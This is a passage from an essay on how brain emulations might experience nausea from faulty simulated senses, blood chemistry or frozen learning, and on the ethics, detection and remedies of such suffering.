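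In healthy people, wearing reversing goggles is the closest comparison to an emulation error that disrupts the brain's predictions about movement. Damage to the cerebellum is a closer anatomical match, and a stroke there often causes vertigo and vomiting. Nausea seems likely if the error affects predictions about head movement, and unlikely if it affects only the hands. The nausea should fade if the learning circuits survived the scan. If the error is in those circuits, the nausea could persist even with learning switched on, and its cause would not be found in the simulated body.

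### Wrong chemistry in the blood

A simulated bloodstream could act on the area postrema and cause nausea without any sensory conflict. Current models avoid this problem only because they leave out the chemistry. Eon Systems says that its fly model largely lacks hormonal changes.

Errors in concentration can have large effects because of how receptors work. In the simplest model, the fraction of receptors that a hormone occupies is

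*c* / (*c* + *K*)

where *c* is its concentration and *K* is the concentration that occupies half of them. Suppose the normal concentration is a tenth of *K*, so that 9% of the receptors are occupied. A concentration ten times too high would raise this to 50%. If a programmer confused two units and made it a thousand times too high, it would reach 99%.

Pregnancy sickness and the nausea from some weight loss drugs, the nearest comparisons, suggest that too much GDF15 or GLP-1 would make an emulation sick even if its senses matched perfectly, provided the scan preserved the relevant cells and their receptors. The effect of GDF15 seems to depend on what the brain is used to, so correcting the level might also cause nausea, for example if an operator omitted the hormone and added a normal amount months later.

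Nausea from weight loss drugs often eases over several weeks, probably because cells become less sensitive to the drug rather than because the brain relearns how the body moves. An emulation with frozen connection strengths might therefore still recover in this way, as long as it simulated changes in its receptors.

### Learning intact, frozen or defeated

Frozen learning means the connections between neurons keep the strengths they had in the scan. Most current models of reconstructed brains work this way. Eon says learning is largely missing from its fly, and Minnick and colleagues added it at only one set of connections. A human emulation built with the same methods would never get used to its body.

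An operator could cause the same problem by accident. If every session began from the original scan, the emulation would lose everything it had learned in earlier sessions, along with any memory of them. It might go through its first hour in the simulated body hundreds of times.

An emulated brain with frozen connections would still respond to a single jolt. The observer uses ongoing activity to correct its estimate of motion within seconds, and nausea should fade after a temporary fault ends. But the emulation would lose the ability to recover from a fault that continues.

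| Fault | Nearest biological case | Nausea expected? | Learning intact | Learning frozen | Error changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal from either ear | Loss of both inner ears | Little, perhaps some at first | Any nausea fades; some unsteadiness remains | Unsteadiness stays; nausea uncertain | Nausea likely if the signal cuts in and out |
| Unequal resting rates | Sudden loss of one inner ear | Yes, possibly severe | Fades within hours or days | Persists | Returns as the imbalance changes |
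| No gravity at the otoliths | Weightlessness | Yes, mainly during head movement | Fades within days | Persists during head movement | Persists, but may ease |
| Late signals | Headset lag | Yes, during head movement | Probably fades | Persists | Fades only partly |
| Errors in the scanned brain | Reversing goggles, damage to the cerebellum | Yes, if head movement is affected | Fades if the learning circuits work | Persists | Fades only partly |
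| Wrong blood chemistry | Pregnancy sickness, weight loss drugs | Yes, if a nauseating substance is too high | May ease over weeks | May still ease if receptors can adjust | Comes and goes with the level |

The entries for intact learning are based mostly on human cases, while those for frozen learning are based on theory because no healthy person has a brain that can't adapt at all. The closest evidence comes from people with chronic seasickness, but researchers don't know whether their brains fail to relearn or are more sensitive to the conflict that remains.

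An emulated brain could partly adapt to errors that vary randomly, because most also have a consistent part. Suppose a simulated ear overstates head speed by an average of 10 degrees a second, with a standard deviation of 5. In Oman's model, nausea depends on the square of the conflict, which here averages 10² + 5² = 125. If the brain learned to expect the average error, this would fall by 80%, to 5² = 25. If the error were purely random and averaged zero, learning would not reduce it.

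The speed of the emulation would also affect how long recovery appeared to take from outside. A brain that needs three days of its own time to adapt would take about seven hours at ten times normal speed and 13 days at 0.23 times. An operator watching the faster emulation might think it had hardly suffered, although it would have experienced three days of sickness.

### A brain without the brainstem

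All these predictions depend on the circuits that connect the balance system to nausea, and early mammalian emulations may lack them. Researchers have concentrated on the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

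SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a much larger simulation with the same gap. It modeled the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A cortex has no vestibular nuclei, solitary tract or parabrachial nucleus, so a conflict between such a model and a simulated body, however severe, could not follow the route that causes nausea in animals.

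The mice studied by Wan and colleagues seem to have partly separate connections for circling and for malaise. An emulation with only the circling connection might move in circles around its virtual room without feeling sick, unless that connection also contributes to malaise.

An emulation without a brainstem might still feel nauseated. Surgeons have sometimes caused nausea in awake epilepsy patients by passing a weak current through the insula, which is part of the cortex, so activity that begins there can evidently produce the feeling when the rest of the brain is present. If the cortex can also produce it alone, software that replaced the brainstem could trigger nausea by sending the wrong signals to the insula. Visual and vestibular signals could also still conflict in the cortex, leaving the emulation badly disoriented even if it never felt sick.

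## Detecting and preventing nausea in an emulation

Anyone worried about the welfare of an emulated mouse would probably think of pain first. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. For example, if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail.

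His reason, given in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the mouse can't feel may cause a great deal of suffering, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some precautions.

Sandberg also suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. He told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that these might work far better than real ones because a programmer could leave out the pain signals. That would avoid the nausea a simulated opioid might cause, but not nausea from a badly matched inner ear.

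The reporter noted that the proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. This criticism of the remedy is fair, but it applies less to Sandberg, whose principle covers every mental property, including nausea. He also lists monotonous surroundings and damaged emulations among his concerns. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which he said that some human emulations might have lives not worth experiencing.

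Later authors also discuss experiences other than pain. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) discusses bodily feelings such as hunger and thirst. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* argues that an emulation could inherit a mental disorder from the original brain or acquire one from flaws in its construction. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation built from scans of thousands of people. Emma's early mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis.

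There appears to be no published work on nausea in emulations, so any test or remedy must be inferred from people and animals. Sandberg's principle at least suggests a standard. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that British animal researchers must try to minimise distress as well as pain. By analogy, spinning an emulated mouse until it was ill would need as much justification as spinning a real one.

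### Chomanski on vulnerability

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that emulations would face a serious problem even if creators could limit their suffering. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. An emulation with a faulty simulated ear would fit this definition, because only the operator could repair the ear, and the operator might decide that the repair wasn't worth the money.

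Chomanski tests his view with a story about a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child will carry an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, change its moods or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept the offer in a world where everyone acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions make it in people's interest to protect the child.

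Chomanski answers the objection that adults make themselves vulnerable all the time, for example by boarding a plane, by noting that passengers choose to do so, and only for a few hours. An emulation can't consent to its own creation, and its dependence might last for its whole existence. This seems to me the best part of his argument because it applies even if the current operator means well, as nobody can promise how the next one will behave.

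Chomanski doubts that licences or ethics boards would be enough, because the people who run them have interests of their own. He prefers competing protection agencies, which emulations could pay from their earnings and leave if the service was poor. Emulated animals couldn't sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages.

Nausea would make both schemes harder to apply. A severely nauseated emulation might be unable to work, and one made apathetic by motion might not bother to change agencies. Anyone suing on behalf of an emulated mouse would first have to show that the mouse felt ill.

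### Whether an emulation would feel anything

None of this would matter to an emulation that felt nothing. Chomanski describes one of the stronger arguments that emulations might not feel anything, which comes from Eric Mandelbaum. In a living brain, signals keep changing from electrical to chemical form and back, and consciousness might depend on those physical changes. A computer could calculate the result of every change without any of them taking place. If so, the emulation would say "I feel sick" at the right moment without feeling sick.

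*only what is alive can be conscious* quotes a related view from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who held that the brain, the body and the environment have to work together. It is unclear whether a simulated body would be enough.

Sceptics also point out that a simulated fire burns nothing. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, replies that a builder could produce the burning by other means, such as acid. Likewise, if consciousness is a pattern of electrical spikes, transistors could produce that pattern. But sceptics like Mandelbaum doubt that consciousness is such a pattern, and even if it is, software that only calculates the spikes might not produce the pattern.

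On the other side, Chomanski cites Tyler Bancroft, who argues that brain cells obey physical laws, so a computer can simulate them as precisely as necessary. This shows that software could copy the brain's activity, but not that the copy would feel anything. The philosopher David Chalmers has a stronger argument. Suppose surgeons replaced a seasick man's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. He would behave as before and go on complaining. If the chips couldn't support feeling, his nausea would either fade while he sincerely insisted it was as bad as ever, or vanish when one particular neuron was replaced. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. A sceptic can accept the first, but then has to explain how someone could be so wrong about feeling sick.

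In the undergraduate thesis *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, Gidney argues that no evidence could settle whether an emulation feels anything. This seems right at least for behavioural evidence, because an accurate emulation would act the same way whether or not it felt anything. Gidney also discusses, but rejects, Peter Carruthers's view that frustrating a creature's desires can harm it even if it feels nothing. On that view, it would be wrong to ignore an emulation that begged for the spinning to stop, even if the emulation felt nothing.

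Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests asking a more practical question: whether a system is a "sentience candidate". In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he says people should take seriously the possibility that an emulated mouse brain would be sentient, because it would repeat the computations of a brain that is sentient. That seems a sufficient reason to look for nausea in an emulation.

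### How to look for nausea

A human emulation could rate its own nausea, as the volunteers on the virtual roller coaster did. Sandberg suggests asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and whether it is in pain. Nausea would need a separate question, because an emulation could be nauseated without being in pain.

An emulation's answers might still mislead. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that people taking tests may exaggerate, become defensive or answer carelessly, though a good test can catch some of this by checking for inconsistent answers. An emulation might have a strong motive to falsely claim that it felt fine if the operator deleted any run that produced complaints.

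Conditioned flavour avoidance would probably be the best behavioural sign of nausea in an emulated animal. An operator could start two copies from the same scan, give both a new flavour, and expose only one to mismatched balance signals. The copies would start with the same brain and the same past, a control that no experiment on living mice can match. If the exposed copy later drank less of the flavour than the other, the mismatch would be the likely reason.

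But the taste-avoidance test requires a simulated mouth, a sense of taste and working memory. An emulation could be sick every day and never avoid the flavour if its learning were frozen, or if the operator restarted it from the original scan before offering the drink again. A negative result would mean little unless the emulation had been shown to avoid a flavour paired with something known to cause malaise, such as simulated lithium chloride, and that check could itself make the animal ill.

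The third method is to look for activity in the parabrachial nucleus and in the cells that produce signs of motion sickness in mice, such as the CCK and Cbln2 neurons. An operator could record all of these cells at once, which no one can do in a living brain. The recordings would be hard to interpret, because some of these cells are also active in animals that aren't nauseated. Linssen and Koene add that researchers can't yet generally decode what a pattern of spikes means. If a scan mislabelled the relevant cells, the operator might also record the wrong ones.

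Nausea is hardest to detect in an emulation that can't act. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that an emulation is nauseated, and uses a behavioural test that detects nausea 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of nausea falls to about 18%. But a paralysed emulation would show nothing whether it was nauseated or not, so the chance would stay at 50%.

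Discover Magazine reports that Henry Greely has a similar concern about lab-grown brain tissue, which has no body to express pain with. An emulation without a mouth couldn't speak, drink or retch, though it might still be able to press a button. For a paralysed emulation, neural activity would be the only evidence of nausea. A paused emulation would not provide even this evidence, because its neurons would not be firing.

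If a human emulation loses the ability to speak, researchers could check it for nausea by comparing its brain activity with recordings made while it could still report nausea. This is only a suggestion, and it could fail if part of the recorded pattern came from preparing to answer.

### What fidelity tests can add

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation matches the original person, and recommend both network and behavioural tests to measure it. Network tests compare how often neurons fire, how synchronised their firing is and how they respond to stimuli. Behavioural tests cover skills such as memory, language, navigating a maze and putting pegs into a board.

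They describe even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient". None of the tests they list measures nausea, so an emulation could pass them all while feeling sick or while lacking the circuits that nausea requires. They also set aside whether emulations would be conscious, so a high score would not settle that question.

Linssen and Koene's approach would be easy to extend to nausea. Before the scan, a volunteer could sit in a tilted, rotating chair and record how long it took to feel nauseated. The emulation would then repeat the test in a simulated chair. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation should match the original person rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Similarly, if the volunteer got sick after ten minutes, the emulation should get sick after about ten minutes. If it never did, the operator would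 have reason to distrust a lack of complaints from it in other situations.

Fidelity tests could also expose errors in the simulation itself. Software advances a brain model in small time steps, and steps that are too long can artificially synchronize the neurons' firing. The operator could run a second copy with steps half as long. If the copy showed no signs of nausea, the original's nausea probably came from the calculation rather than the simulated body.

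Sandberg suggests that abnormal activity could be evidence against consciousness, for example if the emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's. This inference is reasonable when activity is abnormal throughout the brain, but not when the fault is confined to the balance system, because abnormal vestibular signals made some of Balaban's cats retch.

### Comparing the remedies

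An operator could remove the conflict, help the brain adapt to it, block its effects or stop the run. Every entry in the last column of the table is an inference.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Cost to the experiment | Risk of hiding the signs but not the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the signals | The simulated body | People got sicker as headset lag increased | Rules out studies of unfamiliar bodies or gravity | Low |
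| Hold the head still | The movements that cause conflict | 32 of 36 men on an opioid felt no nausea while still | Prevents most natural behaviour | Moderate, since stillness can look like calm |
| Introduce changes gradually | The internal model | Nine steps over 16 days prevented obvious symptoms in a rotating room | Takes time and alters the brain | Low for nausea, but apathy may remain |
| Simulate an antiemetic | The brain's chemistry | Scopolamine works for motion sickness in people | May impair memory and attention | Moderate to high |
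| Silence the vestibular output to the solitary tract | One route to nausea | Activating it made still mice avoid a flavour | Removes a normal connection, with unknown side effects | High |
| Pause the run | All brain activity | None from living brains | Interrupts the experiment | Hides every sign, but presumably stops the feeling too |

Matching the signals is the best first choice because it removes the sensory conflict and leaves the emulation able to show if something is still wrong. It won't help if the fault is in the scanned brain or the simulated blood. A researcher also can't use it to study how a brain copes with half-strength gravity. Gradual change would suit that experiment better, if the emulation can learn.

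Holding the head still works only if head movement causes the conflict, so it wouldn't help if the two simulated ears had unequal resting rates.

A simulated antiemetic requires more caution. It can work only if the emulation includes the right receptors, and many antiemetics prevent vomiting better than they relieve nausea. Scopolamine can also impair memory, so a mouse given it might feel sick and still fail to learn to avoid the flavour, which could be mistaken for relief from nausea.

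Silencing the connection to the solitary tract carries a similar risk. Apparently no one has tested this in moving animals, and the signal might reach the forebrain by another route. A consenting human emulation would be a better first subject than a mouse. The operator could switch the connection off and on without saying when, and see whether the emulation's nausea ratings changed.

Pausing an emulation interrupts its nausea at once, whatever the cause, but doesn't give it time to recover. In Oman's model, the slow part of nausea decays with a time constant of about ten minutes, so about 5% of it would remain after 30 minutes of running with matched signals. A 30-minute pause wouldn't reduce it at all, because no time would pass for the emulated brain. The operator should therefore use the pause to correct the fault, then let the emulation run quietly until the nausea fades.

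Restoring a backup from before the nausea began would be faster. But the emulation would already have been sick, and deleting its memory would not change that. Restoring the backup would also erase any adaptation the emulation had made.

Some faults may have no known repair. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's worry that if people are not allowed to switch off a suffering emulation, they could end up with many emulation "patients" to look after. An emulation that is always nauseated and cannot adapt could be one of them. Keeping it paused would presumably spare it the nausea, but Sandberg leaves open whether storing it indefinitely would be right.
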